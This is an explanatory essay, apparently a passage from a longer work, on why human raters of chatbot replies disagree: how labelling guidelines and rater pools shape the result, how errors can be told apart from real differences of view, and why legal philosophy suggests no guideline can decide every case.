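All these uses treat differing labels as a means to something else, such as a better safety test or a more personal chatbot. Researchers first treated disagreement as noise and later as a useful signal. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that researchers should also preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it reflects the plurality of human values.

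They don't want to keep labels that are mistakes, such as those from a rater who misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Better training or a better interface can reduce such errors. But they report that raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two public sets of comparison data, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that error alone accounts for fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. A developer who reduces each example to one label is therefore mostly discarding real differences of opinion.

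Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting raters as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, publishing each rater's labels, and collecting scores and written comments as well as comparisons. If a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. They accept that this costs more.

The practical advice is good, and a developer could follow most of it without believing that variation has value in itself. That belief matters when individual labels are expensive to keep and bring no improvement the developer can measure, because Xu and colleagues would presumably still keep them. A sceptic could reply that differences among a few dozen recruits on one website aren't the plurality of human values, and that preserving a view doesn't settle how much influence it should have. If one rater in ten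 finds a racist joke harmless, the dataset can record that, but someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should tell the joke.

### Who chooses the standard?

With a prescriptive guideline, somebody makes that decision before the raters start. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied who makes it in outsourced work. They collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at a firm in Argentina. Most of the tasks involved images, social media posts or search results rather than chatbots, but the relationship between client and rater is similar.

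The instructions contained the clients' assumptions, and workers had to apply them. In one task, workers sorted faces into "White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian" or "Ambiguous", US categories that made little sense to many of them. A worker who labelled hateful posts said that the client wouldn't regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but that a Latino would read it differently. In a task on racist images, the client told workers not to label as racist an antisemitic cartoon that showed figures in skullcaps inside an oven, so workers who followed the instructions would all have given it the same label.

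Workers had strong reasons to obey. They typically earned about $20 a week on the platform, and many instructions warned that inaccurate answers would lead to a ban without pay. One set of instructions included the line "We value your individual opinion" but ended with the same kind of threat. Workers who are asked for their opinion but can be punished for a wrong answer will sensibly guess what the client wants to hear. High agreement among them might then show only that they are good at guessing.

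Miceli and Posada attribute the instructions largely to the pursuit of profit, but some of their examples look more like oversights. One client who was having street scenes labelled at first forgot that people also lie on benches, and later updated the rules. For some tasks, one imposed standard is clearly right, since a self-driving car can't learn from workers who each have their own idea of a police car. And because the researchers found many of their interviewees through online groups for workers, the study can't show how common the worst cases are. It does show a serious weakness in the process, which is that workers were often the first to notice that a rule was wrong, but on the platforms they had no way to tell the client.

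The standard can also be openly political. According to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, which drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, xAI told the raters who train its chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One sample prompt was about whether people can be racist against white people. According to CBS News, the documents also said that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but that raters should avoid replies that claim both sides of a debate have merit when they don't.

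A rater can follow both instructions only if they know which debates have two reasonable sides. If the guideline doesn't list those debates, raters will decide by their own politics, much as the short-definition group apparently relied on their own views of the tweets. If the guideline does list them, xAI has taken a position on each one. Other developers take positions too, usually in milder language. When OpenAI asked its InstructGPT raters to flag replies that denigrate a protected group, it relied on a view of which groups deserve protection.

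The best argument for written rules is that people can object to them. Röttger and colleagues point out that a prescriptive guideline puts the chosen belief on paper, where others can review and challenge it. That applies to Google's search manual, which anyone can read, but hardly to xAI's instructions, which the public knows about because someone leaked them. Access to the rules isn't enough either, since the workers in Venezuela could read their rules every day and still had no say in them.

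Asking raters for their own view avoids imposing the company's answer, and raters may care about things that no rule-writer thought of. But the company still chooses the raters. Suppose 70% of younger raters prefer reply A in the care-home example, and 30% of older ones do. In a pool with four younger raters for every older one, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% prefer A. With the proportions reversed, only 38% do. The reward gap between the replies changes from about +0.5 to −0.5, so training pushes the chatbot towards the other reply, even though the guideline is the same. An unbalanced pool is much harder for critics to spot than a bad written rule, especially if the developer doesn't publish who the raters were.

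Bai and colleagues thought that researchers shouldn't settle such questions alone. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect comparison labels and give more of society a say in how it does so. This would take the decision away from companies with a financial interest in it, though someone would still have to appoint the organisation's members.

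A developer could first put the care-home pair to a broad pool of people as an open question and see how they divide. If they split evenly, the developer could write a rule that a reply should set out both considerations and leave the decision to the family, then publish the rule with the split. Users who dislike the rule would at least know who wrote it and how many people disagreed.

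## What do guidelines do when raters disagree?

When five raters split three to two over the care-home replies, they probably disagree about what people owe their parents. On another pair, the same split could occur because two raters misread a sentence, the guideline doesn't cover the case, or the user left out a detail the raters needed. The developer has to know the cause to choose a remedy, since more training won't change the raters' views on care homes and an opinion poll won't establish how far apart to space doses of a medicine.

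### Four causes of a split vote

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's slip | A rater skims the end of a reply and misses that it puts the doses too close together | Have the rater look again |
| A gap in the guideline | A parent writes in Spanish. One reply is in Spanish, the other is fuller but in English, and the guideline doesn't mention language | Add a rule, with this pair as its example |
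| An item that lacks information | A parent asks whether 5 ml is too much, but doesn't give the child's weight or name the medicine | Supply the details, or tell raters what to assume |
| A real difference of view | Two replies lean opposite ways on whether to move an ageing mother into a care home | Record how raters divide. If the product needs one answer, make it an explicit policy |

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, studied how people read while they rate by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse. Raters were especially likely to skip the later parts of replies, so they could miss a mistake near the end of a long answer about fever medicine. Raters who went back to a reply tended to agree with one another more. The study didn't test whether telling people to re-read would help, but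 that seems worth trying.

Missing information is harder to fix in advance. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) points out that collecting the relevant context for every item is often infeasible. A developer can wait to see which items raters disagree on and collect context only for those.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a similar list of causes as a sum. How strongly rater *i* leans towards the correct label for item *j* on occasion *t* is

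μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j stands for the item's true label, β_j for the item's difficulty, ρ_i for the rater's lasting habits, and σ_ijt for momentary influences, such as a distraction. For matters of opinion, μ_j becomes μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the rater's own settled reading of the item.

The term for lasting habits includes repeated errors that are easy to mistake for differences of opinion. In one of their examples, a rater without medical knowledge repeatedly marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false. The rater is sincere but wrong, and the remedy is to train or replace the rater.

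The sum has no term for the guideline because all the raters on a project normally read the same one. A gap in the guideline would show up as a hard item or as raters interpreting the guideline differently.

### Telling mistakes from opinions

Vote counts don't show why raters disagree, so some researchers ask raters for their reasons and later check whether they stand by them. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters labelled 500 pairs of statements by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same raters judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

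One rater made an obvious slip on a pair of statements about Jesuits in Asia. The first statement says that "they" made little effort to convert local people, despite the presence of Jesuits, and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert local people. All four raters marked a contradiction, but one also marked that the second statement followed from the first, with an explanation about a speaker who doesn't understand. Neither statement mentions a speaker, and in the second round all four raters rejected the explanation, including the one who had written it.

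Another pair is harder to classify. The first statement is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. One rater labelled the pair a contradiction and later withdrew the label. The label is an error by the researchers' definition, even though two of the other three raters accepted the explanation for it.

The raters had given 878 labels, counting each label once per pair. The recheck removed 129 of them (15%) and left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so much of the variation remained. Agreement, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only labels whose explanations most of the other raters accepted, but this increase is less impressive because removing labels that other people reject is bound to raise agreement.

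Some of the "errors" found in the recheck may be changes of mind, because raters saw everyone's explanations when they judged their own. The recheck also can't catch the rater who is wrong about vitamin D and remains sure of it. The two rounds took each rater about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per pair. At that rate, a developer who buys 2,000 comparisons a week could use the recheck only on a small sample.

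Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same labels and got opposite results depending on what they counted as an error. When they counted departures from the consensus, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of error of other pairs. Part of that difference is circular, because the researchers had identified the ambiguous pairs from the pattern of labels. When they counted labels that the rater later rejected, ambiguous pairs had somewhat lower odds of error than the rest. Raters who disagreed with the others on an ambiguous pair mostly had a reason and stuck to it, so a developer who treats every minority label as a mistake would delete many labels that raters still stand by.

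Raters can differ in stable ways that are hard to detect from a single label. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to guess which of four raters had produced a given label and explanation. Its accuracy was 57% from one example and 96% from the average of 50, compared with 25% by chance. This is good evidence that raters have habits, but weaker evidence that those habits should be preserved, since some are just ways of writing and a rater can also be consistently careless.

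### What each procedure throws away

Most projects can't question raters about every label, so they need a standard way to handle a divided vote. Suppose ten raters judge whether a reply to the parent is safe. Five say yes, one says no and four choose "unsure".

If the developer drops the four unsure answers, 83% of the remaining raters call the reply safe, so it looks nearly settled even though only five of the original ten said so. Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped 331 "I don't know" answers before their second round, so their figures cover only cases where a rater felt able to choose. Removing the "I don't know" option would be worse, because the four unsure raters would have to guess and nobody could tell their guesses from considered judgements. A skip button leaves even less of a record, and raters who are paid per item have a reason to skip those that take longer.

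An unsure option is most useful if raters also have to say why they are unsure. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers a list of reasons why people might disagree about an item, including missing context, a fuzzy definition, details that are easy to overlook and a need for expertise. Guideline writers can use raters' answers to decide whether to write a rule, find more information or hire an expert. But an unsure option will miss some disagreements, because raters can't always predict them. The crowdworkers predicted disagreement somewhat better than chance on a factual task, but no better than chance when judging sarcasm.

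A tie in a comparison means the rater saw no difference worth recording, and OpenAI lost that information when it dropped tied pairs from InstructGPT's training data. Kraus and Kroll describe a more drastic practice, in which researchers treat low agreement as a sign that an item is hard and exclude it or put it in a separate set. Excluding hard items makes the data cleaner but easier than what users ask, so a model tested on it will look better than it is.

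A majority vote discards the number of raters who disagreed, but it corrects independent mistakes well. If five raters each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time. Voting works poorly when raters tend to make the same mistake. If a misleading phrase leaves each rater with only a 30% chance of reading an item correctly, the majority is right just 16% of the time. Model judges can share mistakes too. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

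In adjudication, a senior rater or a panel settles the disagreement. Kraus and Kroll mention a tie-breaker who judges independently, but this amounts to a majority vote with one more rater. Adjudicators are more useful if they read the reasons on both sides, because they can then recognise a slip or notice that the guideline has no rule for the case. But the result depends on who adjudicates. In the reanalysis by Chew and colleagues, a typical judge accepted a typical explanation about 90% of the time. By their estimates, a fairly strict judge would accept it about 76% of the time and a fairly lenient one about 97% (one standard deviation either way), though these figures are rough because there were only four judges. Adjudication also replaces the losing raters' view with the adjudicator's, which is fine for a dosing interval but much less so for the care home.

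Keeping every label preserves all the raters' judgments, including their mistakes. If the panel is small, the labels also give only a rough estimate of wider opinion. For example, when three of five raters prefer a reply, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such raters who would prefer it runs from 15% to 95%.

### Which disputes can discussion settle?

Discussion gives raters a chance to correct one another before their labels become final. Schaekermann and colleagues had 316 crowdworkers judge whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The researchers put workers who disagreed into groups of three and had them argue in a text chat over two rounds. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". Some people dropped out, which left 308 discussions between two or three workers.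 A dispute counted as resolved if everyone ended with the same label.

Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if members attributed it to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In a group where everyone blamed personal taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of those in a group where nobody did. For a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence, the odds were a little under a quarter. However, the workers named these causes after the discussion, and people who had just failed to agree may have been more willing to call the matter subjective.

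It makes sense that discussion didn't make up for a fuzzy definition. The workers judging people and places had a written definition of "lived in", and some of them said that looking it up had settled the argument. The workers judging sarcasm had no written definition, and even if a few strangers agreed on one in a chat, the next group wouldn't have to follow it.

Groups can resolve a dispute and still agree on the wrong answer. Some of the sentences about people and places had known answers. Among the resolved disputes over these, those that groups attributed to missing context were more likely to end in the correct answer, and those that needed expertise were less likely to. The instructions probably explain the result for missing context. Workers were instructed not to assume anything that wasn't in the sentence, so a group that noticed a gap knew what to answer. No such instruction can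 replace expertise, and three people who don't know how often to give a medicine may well agree on the wrong interval.

Overall, workers were more accurate after discussion. Workers who reconsidered their labels without discussion showed no detectable improvement, whether or not they saw how others had voted. These two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, and the accuracy figures leave out anyone who answered "irresolvable". The researchers also offered a bonus that required a unanimous answer, which gave workers a reason to concede. Still, groups that began split two to one settled on the majority's label only about half the time, so the workers weren't simply following the majority.

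Once raters have discussed an item, their labels are no longer independent, so a kappa calculated from those labels will overstate how well the raters agree on their own. A developer should also keep the labels from before the discussion.

### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

The largest analysis of expert disagreement over chatbot answers is Borgohain and Mariathas's study of HealthBench, where physicians mark whether an answer meets a criterion. The study covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

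A simple yes/no flag for disagreement treats a four-to-one vote like a three-to-two vote. The researchers therefore also calculated the share of pairs of physicians who disagree:

D = 2 × (number who say "met") × (number who say "not met") / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of physicians on the case. For a split of three to two,

D = (2 × 3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.6

because six of the ten possible pairs contain one physician from each side. A four-to-one split gives 0.4. With two physicians, D can only be 0 or 1. Since 94.1% of the cases had exactly two, the finer measure adds little here.

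Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance of the labels, meaning how much the "met" and "not met" marks vary around their average. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance, which means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual records lowered the rate of disputes by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, which means that answers meet some criteria much more often than others. That needn't involve any disagreement, and when they analysed the disputes instead of the labels, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance. Neither the physician nor the criterion explained the remaining 81.8% of the variance in the labels.

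They describe the remaining 81.8% mainly as noise specific to each case, but not all of it is disagreement. Their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes the difference between an answer that clearly meets a criterion and one that clearly fails it. Two physicians on the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies a variance within cases of half that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variance in the labels, and differences between cases account for some 23 of the 81.8 percentage points.

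The disputes were hard to predict. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed, and a model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion did only slightly better than chance. The best lead was missing context. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

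| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with a dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Borgohain and Mariathas report an odds ratio of 2.55 for disputes in cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with cases with no uncertainty. The odds are the share of cases with a dispute divided by the share without, which was 0.28/0.72 for the first group and 0.132/0.868 for the second. For real medical uncertainty the ratio was 1.01, practically no difference. Physicians can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, but they have more trouble when a detail such as the child's weight is missing, perhaps because one wants the chatbot to ask for it and another wants general advice first.

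Even so, these categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. This figure can be small despite an odds ratio of 2.55 because the physicians still agreed in 72% of the cases with missing context. They agreed more often than not in every row of the table, so the best guess for any particular case is that they agreed.

Filling in the missing details would probably prevent some disputes, but some HealthBench conversations test whether a chatbot asks for the information it needs, which they couldn't do if the information were supplied. Those conversations had the highest rate of disputes, at 30%.

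It is also unclear how many of the disagreements were slips, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are even roughly as inconsistent about chatbot answers, two of them will often disagree without holding different views.

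### How many raters does an item need?

Using two physicians per case also misses many disputes. If 80% of physicians would pass an answer, two chosen at random will disagree only 32% of the time. But adding raters costs money that a developer could spend on more items.

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology used simulation to examine this trade-off between labelling more items and collecting more labels per item. A budget of 1,000 labels could cover 1,000 items once each or 50 items 20 times each. The researchers simulated two models. Model A's answers varied in the same way as people's labels, and model B's had extra noise, so a sound evaluation should find A better. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test could show that A was better.

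The answer depended on what the evaluation measured. Accuracy, in this study, is how often the model's most common answer matches the raters' majority label. Total variation compares the split in the model's answers with the split in the raters' labels. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic. When asked repeatedly, one model calls it toxic 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. Both match the majority, so they are equally accurate. But the first has a total variation of 0, while the second is off by 0.3 on each label, for a total of 0.6.

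| Simulated data | Accuracy: labels needed | Best raters per item | Total variation: labels needed | Best raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Labelling a new item helped more than adding another rating to an old one when the metric was accuracy. Extra raters made the majority labels more stable for both the better and the worse model, which narrowed the gap between them. Extra raters were essential when the metric was total variation, because one person's label can't show how people's answers are distributed.

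Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the work, that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but the table supports using fewer raters when only a majority label is needed. Similarly, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents.

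The largest numbers in the table shouldn't be taken literally. With 120 raters per comment, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments. This works in a simulation, where every comment comes from the same statistical distribution, but eight real comments might include seven insults and no threats. Pandita and colleagues also hadn't tested their recommendations on newly collected labels.

The simulation treated every label as if it came from a different person, but real raters label many items, and a lenient rater affects all the items they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling real labels, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. For the toxic comments, which people had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for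 accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure of the whole split. On the latter measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for the chatbot safety data.

A developer who can collect 2,000 labels to test the household chatbot could have one rater label each of 1,200 replies to questions with a checkable answer, such as how to space the doses of a medicine. Another 200 such replies should get two raters each, because measuring reliability takes at least two. The developer could use the last 400 labels to assign 20 raters to each of 20 questions like the one about the care home.

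## Why can no guideline decide every case?

When raters disagree because the guideline has a gap, its author can add a rule, but new gaps keep appearing. Legal philosophers, who have long studied the same problem in statutes, give good reasons to think no author could close them all.

### A clear core and an uncertain edge

Hart (1958), a British legal philosopher, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable ones that share some features with the core and lack others. Someone has to decide whether the word applies to a case in the penumbra, because logic can't settle that question.

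In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of rules their "open texture" and gave two reasons why careful drafting can't remove it. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. Someone who bans cars from a park has chosen quiet over drivers' convenience, but may never have considered whether quiet also matters more than a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. When the child turns up, the rule-maker has to decide. Shankar and colleagues observed that people changed their criteria as they graded, and this "criteria drift" seems to be the same thing.

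Under OpenAI's trade-off rule for InstructGPT, a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes domains. The term "high-stakes domain" also has borderline cases. A child's dose of medicine clearly falls within it, and the length of a film clearly doesn't. But a parent who asks whether to stir honey into a ten-month-old's porridge is asking about both cooking and medicine, because honey can give babies botulism.

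Such cases don't make the easy ones uncertain. Hart thought that lawyers who concentrate on the penumbra can forget that most cases fall outside it. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. If veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, he argued, nobody can tell whether the ban applies without asking what it is for.

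Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replied that the example works only because a truck is plainly a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the ban on vehicles. The words of the ban therefore have a meaning before anyone asks about their purpose, and the truck memorial shows only that following them can give a silly result.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, is closer to Fuller and treats every comparison label as an act of interpretation. This is true in the weak sense that a rater has to read the guideline and the answers, but it exaggerates the problem. Röttger and colleagues' raters nearly always agreed when they had detailed rules, even on disputed tweets.

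### Each definition needs another

An author might try to shrink the penumbra by defining the terms in the trade-off rule:

| Definition added to the guideline | What raters then have to decide |
|---|---|
| "Slightly less truthful" means at most one minor error | Which errors are minor? If a reply repeats a wrong whisking time, is that one error or two? |
| An error is minor if it wouldn't affect what a reasonable user does | How much does a reasonable user already know? |
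| A domain is high-stakes if a wrong answer could cause serious harm | How likely must the harm be? Is a day of vomiting serious? |

The definitions settle some cases. Under the first one, for example, a reply with five errors clearly fails. But each definition also introduces new words that are unclear in some cases. The author could add advice on how to read the definitions, but that advice would also consist of general words, as Hart pointed out about the canons that judges use to interpret statutes. It could therefore reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it.

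A numerical threshold can get raters to agree on bad verdicts. Suppose the author rules that a figure is slightly wrong if it is within 10% of the correct one. A reply that dates the start of the French Revolution to 1889 instead of 1789 then passes, because it is off by less than 6%, while a reply that tells a cook to whisk a sauce for ten minutes instead of six fails, because it is off by 67%.

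Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a more radical version of the argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to add two continues the series correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil may misread the explanation too. If people always needed an interpretation to apply a rule, they would need another to apply that interpretation, and so on without end.

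Wittgenstein thought people can follow a rule without interpreting it, because training and shared practice have taught them how to go on. He therefore didn't conclude that any answer is as good as another. For a guideline's author, this is a reason to have new raters practise on sample pairs and get corrections, since more written instructions aren't enough on their own. Rules are still useful, because almost everyone who learns to add two writes 1,002 after 1,000. Schauer likewise reads Wittgenstein as saying that the conventions of a whole community give words their meaning, so a rater can't defend an odd label by claiming a private meaning of "slightly".

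### Rules that miss their purpose

Even when it's clear what a rule requires, following it may not serve the rule's purpose. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases it needn't, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover. Schauer discusses Fuller's example of a railway station that bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train plainly breaks the rule. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on someone in the street breaks a law against drawing blood there. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's work on rules, gives the under-inclusive example of a ban on drinking under the age of 21, which doesn't cover older people who can't drink responsibly.

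OpenAI's trade-off rule covers some cases it shouldn't, such as a medical reply whose only error is a drug's release year. It also misses some cases it should cover, such as a cooking question that carries a risk of botulism.

According to DeCew, Schauer doesn't consider such rules defective. A rule is a generalisation that people have "entrenched", meaning they let it control their decisions even when it conflicts with the rule's purpose. If raters dropped the rule whenever it seemed to give the wrong answer, they would be using their own judgement, and the rule would add little.

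Whether to hold raters to the rule depends on how good their judgement is. Suppose the rule gives the wrong verdict on 5% of medical pairs, and raters without medical training would be wrong on 15% if they judged freely. They'll make fewer errors by following the rule, even though everyone can name cases where it fails. Physicians who would be wrong on only 3% would do better to judge for themselves. An exception for glaring failures might beat both policies, but then raters have to interpret "glaring". A simpler compromise is to have raters follow the rule and flag any pair where they think it's wrong, so that its author learns where it fails.

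### When is a rule worth writing?

A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing, because lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. The author of a rule works out the answer once, but everyone who applies a standard has to do some of that work, so a rule tends to take less work overall if the same situation comes up often.

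If a rule takes F minutes to write and saves s minutes on each case, it recovers the time spent writing it after F/s cases. In the six-week contract for a household chatbot, about 60 comparisons a week mentioned a brand. If a rule about brands takes ten hours to draft and test, and saves a rater two minutes per pair, it recovers that time after 300 pairs, at the end of week five. For a situation that comes up five times in the contract, telling raters to "use your best judgement" takes much less time than writing a rule. But this calculation leaves out the harm mistakes can do, so a rare question about an overdose may deserve a rule even if the rule never saves as much time as it took to write.

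Even common situations may not suit a fixed rule. Hart observed that fixed rules work best where one feature nearly always outweighs everything else. Lawmakers can forbid killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because hardly any circumstances make it acceptable. What counts as careful varies much more with the situation, so the law requires only "reasonable care".

Guidelines cover some matters that a fixed rule can settle and others that require judgment. A chatbot should almost never invent a phone number, so a rule can forbid it. How warm a reply should be depends on the user, the problem and what has already been said. A rule that required one expression of sympathy per reply would be easy to apply but often give bad results.

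### How much is left to the rater?

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how often a list of principles leaves the choice to the rater. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each principle separately, GPT-4o judged which of two answers followed it better, if either did. The researchers then sorted the pairs of answers into three groups:

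- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer, so the rater has no guidance.

Principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs in two public sets of safety comparisons. Guideline writers can't easily eliminate both conflicts and pairs that no principle covers. Buyl and colleagues explain that adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but probably creates more conflicts. Making the principles more specific reduces conflict but can leave more pairs uncovered.

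The researchers also worked out which principles the raters had favoured in conflicts. Suppose "be helpful" and "reject cruelty" conflict in 50 pairs of answers, and raters choose the less cruel answer in 40 of them, so "reject cruelty" wins 80% of the time. The logistic function used in reward models can turn such win rates into a priority score for each principle. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, between the two scores.

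The raters who labelled Anthropic's harmlessness data followed a rough order of priority that nobody had given them. The principles against conspiracy theories, cruelty, and racism and sexism ranked near the top, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, and no principle prevailed every time.

The raters also went against the consensus of the principles in 28.9% of the pairs that had one, which Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary. That seems too harsh. These raters never saw the 21 principles, because Anthropic had let them decide what "harmful" meant. The consensus was also based on GPT-4o's judgments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even a single principle can take discretion. Some of the 28.9% is probably also ordinary noise.

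Even a long, detailed guideline can't decide every case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested the detailed specification that OpenAI publishes for how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, and had three model judges check five OpenAI models' answers to a sample of them against the specification. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of those where their answers differed most.

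If five quite different answers all break the specification, the specification may be at fault. In one example, an instruction to assume users have good intentions clashed with the safety rules, so a model would break the instruction by refusing and the rules by helping. Zhang and colleagues also found gaps. When a user wanted to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed them all because the specification didn't distinguish between a bare refusal and a helpful one.

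The judges often disagreed. On 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and the overall kappa was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for deliberately leaving out well-established science. A rater deciding whether this reply was "slightly less truthful" would also have to decide whether such an omission makes a reply less truthful.

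Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the specification. Some of it may come from differences in strictness, since Claude flagged 48% of the answers and the other two judges flagged about 36% each. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday use.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports wide disagreement on ordinary chatbot conversations too. Five model judges checked replies against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, the judges failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed in more than 85%. This rule hardly has a core, because it's unclear what a soup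 recipe, for example, would have to contain to comply.

He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from law. One was to tell the judges how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of judges who give each verdict. D is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the judges had no instructions on how to read the rule. Which instructions helped depended on the rule.

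The other remedy was to have a model reword a rule and keep the version that caused the least disagreement. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. When it was reworded to require only that replies not "promote or condone" them, the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. That is a large improvement, but much of it probably came from making the rule less demanding. A reply unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, meets the new requirement but not the old one.

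Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a developer who wanted the chatbot to speak out against torture would have lost that requirement in the new version. The researchers accept that a more consistent rule may not be what its author intended. They tested the new wordings on only one model, told to read each rule in twelve ways, so the results don't show that different models or people would agree.

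### Deciding by precedent

A developer can keep a store of decided cases and have raters look for the most similar one, instead of defining "slightly". In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Chen and Zhang propose that a person or a model retrieve past cases, select those that apply and base the new judgement on them. Google's search manual already does something like this on a small scale by including examples of similar results with different ratings.

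Precedents let the author decide individual cases without writing a rule that covers all of them. One entry might record that an hour's error in the time between doses isn't slight, and another that four extra minutes of whisking is a slight error. Raters who weren't present for a decision can also look it up.

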